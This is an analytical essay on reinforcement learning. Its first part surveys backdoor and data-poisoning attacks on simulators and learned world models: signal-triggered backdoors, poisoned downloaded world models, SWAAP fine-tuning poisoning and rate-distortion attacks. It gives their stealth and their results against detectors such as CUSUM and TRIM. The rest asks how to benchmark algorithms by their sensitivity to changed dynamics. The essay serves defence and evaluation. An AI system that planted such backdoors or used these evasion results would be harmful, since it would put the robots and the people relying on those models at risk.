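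These disturbances are not very stealthy. The paper gives d as 0.2, which is the correct change in probability for each sideways slip, but the probability of moving as intended drops by 0.4. Each disturbed move produces about 0.38 nats of evidence, so a detector that knew both kernels would have strong evidence after about twelve such moves, though a run on a small grid might end before then. An engineer could also find the policy's weakness before deployment by testing it on a more slippery grid. That test would not expose a Daze backdoor, which needs its signal to activate.

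### Learned models of the environment

A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from data. It usually compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. An agent can use these predictions to plan, or to train a policy entirely on runs the model generates. Large world models are expensive to train (Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was trained on 4,096 high-end graphics processors), so most engineers will download one instead of training their own.

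*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only the downloaded model. The victim chooses the task, supplies clean data, and trains a policy or runs a planner without seeing the signal. The poisoned model works on the same principle as Daze. The signal puts the model in a latent state from which one action appears to lead to a better future than the others, so the victim's own planning or training selects that action.

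For a simulated walker, the victim's policy earned a return of 961 without the signal and 42 with it. The same signal had no effect on a policy trained in a clean model, so the signal alone did not cause the drop. When the victim trained the walker to run instead of walk, the signal still reduced the return from 445 to 40, although only four of the six joints followed the attacker's command. A planner that had to push an object into position succeeded 82% of the time without the signal and 1.3% of the time with it.

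Ordinary performance sometimes fell more. A four-legged robot's clean return dropped from 697 to 519, which might have made a careful user suspicious. But prediction error on clean data did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Moderate further training on clean data preserved ordinary performance and left the backdoor in place. More aggressive training could remove the backdoor, but only after badly damaging ordinary control.

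In these experiments, normal behaviour returned when the signal disappeared. *TrojanWorld* (2026) treats persistence after the signal disappears as a separate question. The answer matters for any defence that relies on removing a suspicious object from view.

An attacker may not need to alter the world model. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) made hard-to-see changes to video frames that cause a clean world model to predict badly. The recordings still show a robot behaving safely. The researchers planted a backdoor in PPO policies for a simple navigation task by making predictions collapse unless the agent chose a particular action. The policies did as well as clean ones when the signal that triggers the backdoor was absent.

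They had less success with Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which generates videos from written instructions. With a familiar camera angle and specific instructions, the attack produced the dangerous behaviour in at most 25% of videos, and in none for six of the nine objects. Unfamiliar angles and vague instructions raised the rate to between 5% and 100%, depending on the object. The videos were too unrealistic to train a robot policy, so this part of the attack remains a proof of concept. If such videos become more realistic, the harm could spread widely because, as *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out, one poisoned generator can contaminate many training runs.

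### A slightly wrong model that plans badly

Engineers also change world models after release by fine-tuning them on data from their own robots. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, an attack on this stage. The attacker can replace the recorded next state in a limited share of the data, and aims to reduce performance in general, without using a signal.

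SWAAP first looks for a harmful world model P̂ that stays close to the true kernel P:

minimise R(π̂, P) + λ × ( prediction error of P̂ )

where π̂ is the policy that looks best under P̂. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying close to the truth. The first term rewards a large transfer loss. In a second stage, SWAAP chooses false records that push ordinary fine-tuning towards P̂. It also keeps the error in each false record similar to the errors that the clean model makes anyway.

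Hu and colleagues mainly attacked TD-MPC2, a planning method that had learned from a million clean transitions. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 more, 10% of them false. Average returns fell on all twelve tasks in the main test, by 4% to 25%. A simulated humanoid's walking return, for example, fell from 868 to 775. Random false records did slightly more harm than SWAAP on one task and clearly more on another, so choosing the target carefully did not always help.

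The attack could do much more damage when the false records were allowed to be more conspicuous. The humanoid's return then dropped to 521 with 10% false records and to 242 with 30%, though results varied widely between runs. With 500 false records in a set of 25,000 instead of 5,000, the return was 679, so extra clean data weakened the attack but did not cancel it.

Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of defence:

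- Screening the records before training. A CUSUM detector looked for unusually large prediction errors. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it flagged 8% of poisoned runs and 6% of clean ones, so it was almost useless. Against a less careful version of the attack, it flagged 40% of poisoned runs.
- Discarding suspicious records during training. A method called TRIM dropped the 20% of records with the largest errors. This made the attack worse, reducing the humanoid's return from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM threw away clean records and kept false ones.
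- Checking the model's predictions after training. The model's average relative error on the pushing task rose from 0.080 to 0.171, which an engineer might well notice. On humanoid walking it rose only from 0.092 to 0.110.

They do not claim that the finished model is indistinguishable from a clean one, but the robot may already be acting on the model's predictions by the time errors show. None of the detectors was designed for this attack, and the attacker in the main tests knew the victim's model exactly. A defender can also simply check that each step in a stored run begins in the state where the previous step ended. An attacker can pass this check by changing both copies of the state, but this weakens the attack.

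### Training data that reveals nothing

A victim who knows how an attack works can sometimes undo it. For example, if an attacker always makes dry floors look wet and wet floors look dry, the victim can conclude the opposite of what it sees. In a 2025 paper on "provably invincible" attacks, Lu and colleagues propose a rate-distortion attack designed to prevent even an informed victim from undoing it.

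Let X be the true kernel and Y the kernel that the victim learns from the training data. The attacker chooses the probability of showing each Y for each X, so as to minimise the mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures the victim's uncertainty before training, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. If two kernels are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if training identifies the kernel with certainty, and zero if the victim learns nothing about it. The attacker also has a limit on the average cost of replacing one kernel with another.

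In an example from Lu and colleagues, B sends probing drones to learn whether its opponent, A, has a strong air defence, and plans a large attack based on what they find. B initially thinks A is equally likely to have one or not. A tosses a coin. On heads, A uses an air defence against all the probing drones, borrowing one if necessary, and on tails A uses none. The probes meet a defence half the time whether or not A has one, so B learns nothing about which is true. If A misled B only 10% of the time, the probes would provide about 0.53 bits of information, and B would guess correctly 90% of the time.

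The harm to the victim has a lower bound:

R ≥ εPe

R is the expected regret, the loss compared with an agent that knows the true kernel. Pe is the probability that the best possible guess about X, given Y, is wrong. In every possible environment, any policy other than the best one loses more than ε.

The proof is short. Since each kernel has a different best policy, a victim who chose the best policy would also have identified the kernel. No method identifies the kernel with an error rate below Pe, so the victim chooses a wrong policy at least that often and loses more than ε each time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then links Pe to the mutual information:

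Pe ≥ ( H(X) − I(X;Y) − 1 ) / log₂(number of kernels)

With a thousand equally likely kernels and no information, this gives an error rate of at least 90%. With only two kernels, it gives a useless lower bound of zero, although B's guess is actually wrong half the time.

Suppose the walking robot is equally likely to face a dry or a wet floor and can't tell from training which is real. Walking fast averages 69.4 points and walking slowly averages 60, so the robot should walk fast. It then loses nothing on a dry floor and 12.1 points on a wet one, for an expected regret of about 6.1. The bound gives the same figure, with ε just under 12.1 and Pe = 0.5. A robot that trusted its training would lose 31.0 points if a dry floor looked wet and 12.1 if a wet floor looked dry, for an expected regret of 10.8. Knowing about the attack lowers expected regret by 4.7 points, even though the robot still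 can't learn which floor is real.

In a three-state example, Lu and colleagues calculated a regret equal to 44.3% of the best achievable value. They also tested Q-learning and DQN, but the victim in those experiments followed a policy learned from false data, so the results do not measure how well an informed victim could do.

### How invincible the attack is

"Invincible" means that no analysis of the poisoned data can recover the missing information, but the damage need not be large. Data with zero mutual information are as useful as no data, so an informed victim loses no more than it would by relying only on what it knew before training.

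The victim may already know a great deal about the environment. The theory assumes a known list of possible kernels with known probabilities. If B were already 99% sure that A had no air defence, B's best guess would be wrong at most 1% of the time. Prior knowledge also weakens the version of the attack that randomly relabels states, because the victim must find every relabelling plausible, and a robot would have good reason to doubt records that showed it falling upwards.

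The bound also requires that the possible kernels have different best policies. Fast walking is best whenever the risk of a fall per step is below about 0.0067, so confusing a risk of 0.001 with one of 0.005 doesn't reduce the robot's return. Also, ε is positive only if the victim chooses from a limited set of policies. Otherwise, the robot could walk fast except for one slow step in a million, which is a different policy from always walking fast but gives almost the same return.

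The most fragile assumption is that the victim never gets clean data. In 1,000 fast steps on the real floor, with someone to stand it up after each fall, the robot would fall about once if the floor is dry and about eleven times if it is wet. Choosing a gait on this evidence reduces the expected regret from 6.1 to about 0.15. In the air-defence example, the first drones of the real attack would provide clean data, and B could then call back the rest.

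The attack also does not need randomness, although Lu and colleagues present randomness as its main advantage over deterministic attacks. A could use an air defence against every probe, whatever the truth, and B would again learn nothing. With the costs in their numerical example, the lowest-cost attack that reveals nothing always shows the victim the same kernel. A victim can reverse a deterministic attack only if different true kernels still look different under it.

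### Checking a simulator

Reading the code is the most direct way to check a conventional simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators for this reason, though they warn that inspection can miss things. Reading the code is of little use for a learned world model, because the model's behaviour depends on millions of parameters that nobody can read as instructions.

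An engineer can also run the same actions in a second simulator from an independent source. If an attack alters 0.5% of steps, 600 randomly chosen steps have a 95% chance of including at least one altered step. Recognising an altered step is difficult because two unaltered simulators also differ in how they model friction and contact, and both may add random disturbances. The comparison should cover whole runs as well as single steps, since an altered simulator's response can depend on what happened earlier in the run.

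A more specific test is whether disturbances depend on the agent's actions. Ordinary domain randomisation disturbs an agent whatever it does, but a simulator that trains an agent to respond to a signal in one way must produce worse outcomes for other responses. Records from early in training are the most useful, because these worse outcomes become rarer as the agent learns to avoid them. Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for links of this kind but expect false alarms to be a problem. No one has yet shown that such a detector works.

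Existing defences against backdoors often need clean data for comparison, which a malicious simulator cannot supply. Data from the real environment can be used instead, and they are also the best remedy for a rate-distortion attack. For a fine-tuned world model, an engineer can compare prediction errors on trusted data before and after the update. This comparison might have exposed SWAAP on the pushing task, where the error doubled. It would probably miss a backdoor, because trusted data are unlikely to contain the signal that triggers it.

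## Should algorithms be judged by their sensitivity to changed dynamics?

Researchers usually compare learning algorithms by the return that their policies earn in the training environment. A policy with a hidden backdoor can do well on that test, and so can one that will fail as soon as the floor gets wet. The argument for also judging algorithms by their sensitivity, the return they lose for a given size of dynamics shift, has four premises:

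1. The dynamics in deployment differ from the dynamics in training.
2. Return in the training environment does not predict return after a shift.
3. Researchers can measure sensitivity in a way that allows a fair comparison between algorithms.
4. Measuring it would change which algorithm an engineer chooses.

Few people would dispute that a robot's dynamics differ between training and use. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two such differences, taken from the logs of a real two-armed robot that fits a battery into a computer mouse. The robot carried out commands 83 milliseconds late, with random errors of about 0.020 radians. Both values were further from the nominal simulation than the mildest settings in the paper's tests. But the rules of chess are the same in training and afterwards, so developers of a chess program have less reason to care about sensitivity.

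### Training return is an unreliable guide

The walking robot shows how training return can mislead. Fast walking earns 31 points more than slow walking on the dry floor but 12.1 points less on the wet one. This proves that the ranking of the two gaits can reverse, but not that such reversals are common.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for agents that learn from images. Seven algorithms learned to control one model of robot arm and were then tested on two others without further training. The same command moves a different arm differently, so the dynamics changed, as did the arm's appearance. Returns were between 406 and 461 on the original arm and between 76 and 103 on the new ones. The algorithm with the highest training return, DrQ-v2,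 had the lowest return on the new arms. Across all seven, the correlation between training return and return on the new arms is about −0.5. Training return was clearly no help in choosing between these algorithms, but seven are too few to establish a negative relationship, and Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published graphs.

Wibowo and colleagues' own experiment gave a different result. DQN, PPO and A2C (an older method that, like PPO, learns from fresh experience) had to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of the 400 episodes, the obstacles began to move one cell per step, and the agents kept learning. In separate runs, they shifted the agent's view of the grid by one cell in each direction, which falsifies the observations without changing the dynamics. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

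| Algorithm | Before the change | After obstacles began to move | After the view was displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 96% | 80% | 44% |
| A2C | 81% | 59% | 56% |
| PPO | 73% | 46% | 76% |

When the dynamics changed, the algorithm that had done best before also did best afterwards and lost the least. When the observations changed, the order reversed. Several differences between the algorithms were small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact order might change in a larger experiment. Still, training return is only sometimes a good guide to performance under a shift, and an engineer can't tell when it is without testing under that shift.

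### Ways to measure sensitivity

A degradation curve plots a policy's return against the size of a shift. Researchers can summarise the curve in several ways, and the choice affects which policy looks better. The table compares the robot's two gaits as the probability q of a fall on each fast step rises from 0.001 to 0.011.

| Measure | Fast walking | Slow walking |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over the range | 64.9 | 60 |
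| Worst return in the range | 47.9 | 60 |
| Slope: initial loss for each 0.001 rise in q | 8.2 | 0 |
| Area: average loss over the range | 26.1 | 0 |
| Smallest rise in q that takes the return below 50 | 0.0091 | None |

Fast walking has the higher average return, but slow walking does better on every other measure. The average depends on the range of q. If q can rise to 0.02, fast walking averages 53.0, which is lower than slow walking's average. The smallest shift that causes failure depends on how failure is defined. If the robot needs a return of at least 70, fast walking tolerates a rise in q of 0.0033, while slow walking fails even when q hasn't changed.

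The average and worst returns measure how well a policy performs after a shift. The slope and area measure how much return it loses, which is sensitivity in the strict sense. Benchmarks described as tests of robustness mostly report returns after shifts, so a policy can rank first on them and still lose more return than its rivals.

Different kinds of shift have no common scale, and neither do different physical parameters. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Blur that altered the images by 13% reduced its performance to a third of the nominal level. Brightening altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A comparison between algorithms can avoid this problem by testing every algorithm on the same list of shifts, but anyone who averages the results still has to decide how much weight to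 give each kind of shift.

### One policy or the algorithm that produced it

An engineer about to deploy a robot needs to know the sensitivity of one finished policy. Someone choosing how to train the robot needs to know about the algorithm, which can produce a different policy on every run. If πᵢ is the policy from training run i, a natural definition for the algorithm is the average loss over n runs:

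sensitivity = (1/n) Σᵢ [ R(πᵢ, P) − R(πᵢ, P′) ]

An algorithm's average drop in return may not match the drop of any policy it produces. Suppose an algorithm learns fast walking in half of its runs and slow walking in the other half. Its average return drops by about 21.6, from 75.5 on the dry floor to 53.9 on the wet one, but half of its policies lose 43.1 and the other half lose nothing. The engineer could train several policies, test each on a wet floor and keep one that suits the job. The spread between runs is useful to that engineer but a risk for someone who can train only one policy.

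An algorithm's sensitivity also depends on its training time, hyperparameters, and simulators. Two versions of PPO can differ more in sensitivity than PPO and SAC do, so a sensitivity score applies to the whole training setup rather than to the algorithm alone.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, an early attempt to compare robust algorithms on the same changes in dynamics. The suite has six simulated control tasks and a range of physical parameters for each. In the hardest version of the one-legged Hopper task, for example, the tests vary friction, torso mass and thigh mass together over a regular grid.

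Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five of the tasks, with ten training runs of five million steps for each. All five built on TD3:

- plain TD3, trained under nominal dynamics
- domain randomisation over the range of parameters
- M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that chooses parameters from the range
- RARL, which trains against an opponent that applies forces
- NR-MDP, which trains against an opponent that alters the agent's actions.

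They rescaled the scores so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on each task, then averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Worst return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case return and domain randomisation had the best average return, and each method is designed to maximise the measure on which it did best. RARL did better than plain TD3 in the worst case but worse on average, so the choice between them depends on the measure, as it does for the robot's two gaits.

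M2TD3's worst-case lead is less certain than it appears in the table. If the published error ranges are standard deviations across the ten runs, its advantage over domain randomisation is clear only on the four-legged Ant task. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3 scored 1.0 with an error range of 3.32. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that such variation prevents firm conclusions on many tasks.

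The choice of disturbances also favoured some methods. M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on the parameters that the test varied, while RARL and NR-MDP trained against forces and altered actions. On Hopper, the listed range for torso mass ends at 3.0, below the nominal 3.53, so every test used a lighter torso than the one TD3 had trained with.

Robust Gymnasium followed in 2025 with more tasks and more channels of interference. Gu and colleagues separated disturbances present throughout training from those that appear only afterwards. PPO's returns on HalfCheetah dropped quickly when the noise appeared only after training. In Wibowo and colleagues' table of the results, random action noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return from 5,751 to 3,790, and noise of 0.15 reduced it to 3,072. Like other interference with actions, this noise amounts to a dynamics shift.

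Gu and colleagues also tested four robust algorithms under changes to the environment, but not all on the same tasks. They tested one on Ant and Hopper with varying gravity, wind and body shape, and the other three with changes to a door or to an object that a robot arm had to lift. The results show weaknesses in particular algorithms but don't rank all four.

### Twenty algorithms under 220 changes

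*RobustRLlib*, from October 2026, allows a much broader comparison. Its first experiment covers 20 algorithms, six standard and fourteen robust, under 220 altered conditions. Half of the conditions are for online algorithms, which learn by acting. The rest are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on each task, froze the policies, and tested them for 20 episodes in every condition. They converted returns to a common scale:

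score = 100 × (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

Each task has a fixed low and a fixed high reference return. On several tasks, the low one comes from a random policy and the high one from an expert.

Chen and colleagues grouped the shifts into four levels. For three simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The robust algorithms scored higher on average than the standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, so their average dropped 5.2 points more. Judging the two groups only by this drop would favor the lower-scoring standard algorithms.

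The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. Each figure in the table below is an average over the altered conditions. The middle column compares robust methods with the standard algorithm they build on, where Chen and colleagues included it. The right-hand column compares the robust methods as a group with the average of all six standard algorithms.

| What the robust methods do | Gain over their own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
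|---|---|---|
| Vary or disturb the simulator | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Change how an online agent learns | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Change how an offline agent learns | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Learn offline with a generative model of the dynamics | +2.5 | +9.8 |
| Alter the recorded data | −0.1 | +7.6 |

Generative models rank first in the right-hand column and fourth in the middle one. All three methods in this group build on IQL, an offline algorithm that on its own scores about 7.3 points above the average standard algorithm in these conditions. Most of the group's advantage therefore comes from IQL. The 95% interval for what the generative models add is −0.3 to +4.9, which includes zero. An engineer who trains an agent only on recorded data would gain more by picking the right standard algorithm than by adding a generative model to it, so testing standard algorithms under shifts is worthwhile even for someone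 with no interest in robust methods.

A second experiment tested each kind of interference separately on Hopper, with 22 conditions for online algorithms and 22 for offline ones. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA, a version of PPO, did best under false observations and altered actions. ATLA-SA trains against false observations, so one would not predict its lead on altered actions from its design. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it does best.

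These comparisons do not separate the effect of each method's main idea from the effects of the rest of its training recipe. ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO and one million for SAC. It also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which may help it detect altered dynamics. Chen and colleagues kept the longer training because the method's official configuration uses it. That is a reasonable way to test a published recipe, but it does not show whether ATLA-SA's lead came from the extra training steps, the memory or the training against false observations.

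Domain randomisation had a different advantage in the main comparison because its training on the walking and running tasks varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, and the tests changed the same three quantities. Its scores are evidence that it can cope with larger changes in those quantities, but weaker evidence that it can cope with kinds of change it did not train on.

### The robot that always walks slowly

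A robot that always walks slowly has no sensitivity to q, but it earns 60 where 91 is available. One that stands still earns nothing on any floor, so no shift can reduce its return. Ranking algorithms by sensitivity alone would therefore reward policies with consistently low returns. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of a shift's immediate impact, warning that preserving low performance is not good generalisation.

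Slow walking is also insensitive only to this change, and a floor that caused falls during slow steps would lower its performance too. A low sensitivity score applies only to the shifts that were tested, so a policy can look safe because the test left out a shift that would lower its performance.

Reporting return alongside sensitivity would reveal the poor performance of the robot that stands still, but it wouldn't determine whether to walk fast or slowly, since each is better on one floor. An engineer who knows how often the floor will be wet can choose by expected return. Fast walking has an average return of 91.0 − 43.1p when the probability of a wet floor is p, so slow walking is better only if p exceeds about 72%. With reliable probabilities for every shift, the engineer would not need a separate measure of sensitivity.

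Sensitivity matters because engineers seldom have such probabilities. A warehouse operator may know that floors get wet but not how often, and an attacker doesn't choose shifts at random. In such cases, separate returns for several named shifts are more useful than one combined score, because each user can weight them differently.

### When the best policy changes

Of the 43.1 points that fast walking loses on the wet floor, 31.0 are the best-policy loss, which no policy could avoid. Counting them against the policy blames it for the floor. A fairer measure for this purpose is the shortfall from the best policy available after the shift:

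shortfall = R(π′, P′) − R(π, P′)

where π′ is the best policy for the changed dynamics P′. The next table adds an ideal robot that recognises the floor at once and chooses the better gait.

| Policy | Return on dry floor | Return on wet floor | Loss from the shift | Largest shortfall on either floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk fast | 91.0 | 47.9 | 43.1 | 12.1 |
| Always walk slowly | 60 | 60 | 0 | 31.0 |
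| Recognise the floor | 91.0 | 60 | 31.0 | 0 |

The ideal robot does at least as well as the slow walker on both floors, but it loses 31.0 points from the shift while the slow walker loses none. An engineer who minimised sensitivity would therefore reject the better robot. Ranking by shortfall puts the ideal robot first and, unlike ranking by worst return, puts fast walking above slow walking.

In a complex task nobody knows the best policy, so researchers would have to estimate it by training another agent in the changed environment. If that agent learns badly, the original agent's shortfall will look too small. The estimate also requires new training for every shift, which takes far more computation than testing a finished policy.

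For agents that keep learning, Wibowo and colleagues propose measuring recovery over time. They record the change in performance immediately after the shift, the lowest point, the time needed to reach a target, and the recovery gain, which is the rise from the lowest point to the end of the test. They then combine several quantities into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

score = √( Z_final × Z_end ) / ( 1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end) )

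Z_end is the performance at the end of the test, T is the recovery time, H is the length of the test after the shift, and G is the recovery gain. Z_final is the average performance after the shift, adjusted towards the average before the shift. In the grid with moving obstacles, DQN scored 0.837, A2C 0.446 and PPO 0.386.

The adjustment makes the score hard to interpret. After the change to its view of the grid, DQN succeeded in 44% of episodes on average, but its Z_final was 0.644 because it had succeeded in 96% before the change. Part of an agent's score for adapting therefore reflects how well it performed before the change.

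Two of the separate measures also have problems. Recovery time counts as zero for any run that never drops below its own earlier average, even if that average was low. This may explain why PPO had a shorter average recovery time than DQN with moving obstacles (84 episodes against 91), although PPO ended at 40% success and DQN at 91%. Wibowo and colleagues averaged success over the previous 50 episodes, so one failed episode could lower the figure for immediate impact by at most 0.02. All their figures for immediate impact lie between −0.020 and 0.004, so they show almost nothing about how much each shift reduced success.

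The curves of success over time avoid these problems. They show that DQN's success rate nearly returned to its earlier level after the obstacles began to move, while PPO's recovered little. But for a robot, the curves would also need to show damage during learning, because a robot that breaks in its first fall cannot keep learning.

### The choice of shifts

A benchmark's designers choose which shifts to include and how large to make them, and these choices can determine the result. Chen and colleagues report that changed dynamics did more damage than false observations, delays or moved goals on two tasks. In one task, where a robot arm pushes an object, they multiplied the joint damping by factors from 0.02 to 1,800, while the sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's usual variation. They took the ranges from an earlier study of domain randomisation, so they did not invent them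 to favour a conclusion. But dynamics would probably have looked less important with a narrower range.

Measurements from real machines give a better basis for the ranges. For instance, an engineer who knows that the two-armed robot has an 83-millisecond delay can see which part of a degradation curve matters for that machine. Where no measurements exist, designers can at least publish the whole curve, so that readers can look up the effect of the shift they expect.

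Once a list of shifts becomes a standard, developers will train on it, so a high score may show only that an algorithm was trained on the test shifts. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping some kinds of shift out of training. Testing the same kind of shift at a different size, such as 40% after training at 10%, is a weaker safeguard. Wibowo and colleagues recommend limiting any claim of robustness to the components and changes that the researchers tested. A buyer can check a claim such as "robust to motor strength between 60% and 140% of nominal", though it is less impressive than "robust".

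Random or evenly spaced shifts can miss the worst case. Suppose a policy fails only when three parameters all lie in the worst tenth of their ranges. Only one random setting in a thousand meets that condition, so a hundred random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Most of the 220 conditions in the main *RobustRLlib* comparison change one quantity at a time, so they can't reveal such combinations. Random search did far worse than a learned search in the attack on Hopper's masses, and Gu and colleagues found a similar difference for false observations. PPO's return fell further when a language model chose the disturbances than when they came from uniform noise in the same range.

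Researchers can add an adversarial search to the test, with the same computing budget for every algorithm. A policy may survive because the search was poor, and how well a search works can depend on the policy's network. The gradient-based attack on observations in *RobustRLlib*, for example, needs a network without memory, but ATLA-SA's network has memory. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to run several kinds of search and report the most damaging result for each policy.

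### What a useful report would contain

The evidence supports measuring performance under changed dynamics, but not ranking algorithms by a single sensitivity score. A useful report would give the return under nominal dynamics, the return at each size of each shift, the worst case found by search, and the variation between training runs. For agents that adapt, it would also show performance over time. Readers can use these figures to work out the average return, the worst return, or the size of shift that causes failure, whichever suits their application.

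Such a report can take little computation to produce when a simulator is available. In its main comparison, *RobustRLlib* tested an online Hopper policy under 24 altered conditions for 20 episodes each, which takes at most 480,000 steps. SAC needed a million steps to train, and testing skips the computationally intensive network updates. On real hardware, each test on a slippery floor may damage the robot, so engineers would have to run fewer tests or rely on an inaccurate simulator.

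Return may also leave out something the user cares about. Chen and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to open a drawer under fourteen conditions outside its training range. PPO with domain randomisation and a safety-oriented method called SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, so they would seem equally robust if judged on success alone. But SPiDR kept the strain on the joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO did so in none.

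None of these benchmarks limits how detectable its shifts are. An engineer worried about hidden attacks could compare policies under shifts that produce the same amount of evidence, measured by KL divergence, instead of the same change in friction or mass. With a limit of 4.6 nats over 10,000 steps, an attacker can lower the fast walker's score by 8.2 points but can't lower the slow walker's, because its first fall would reveal the attack. This comparison favours slow walking, but the robot would still lose 31 points on every dry floor to avoid a possible loss of 8.2.
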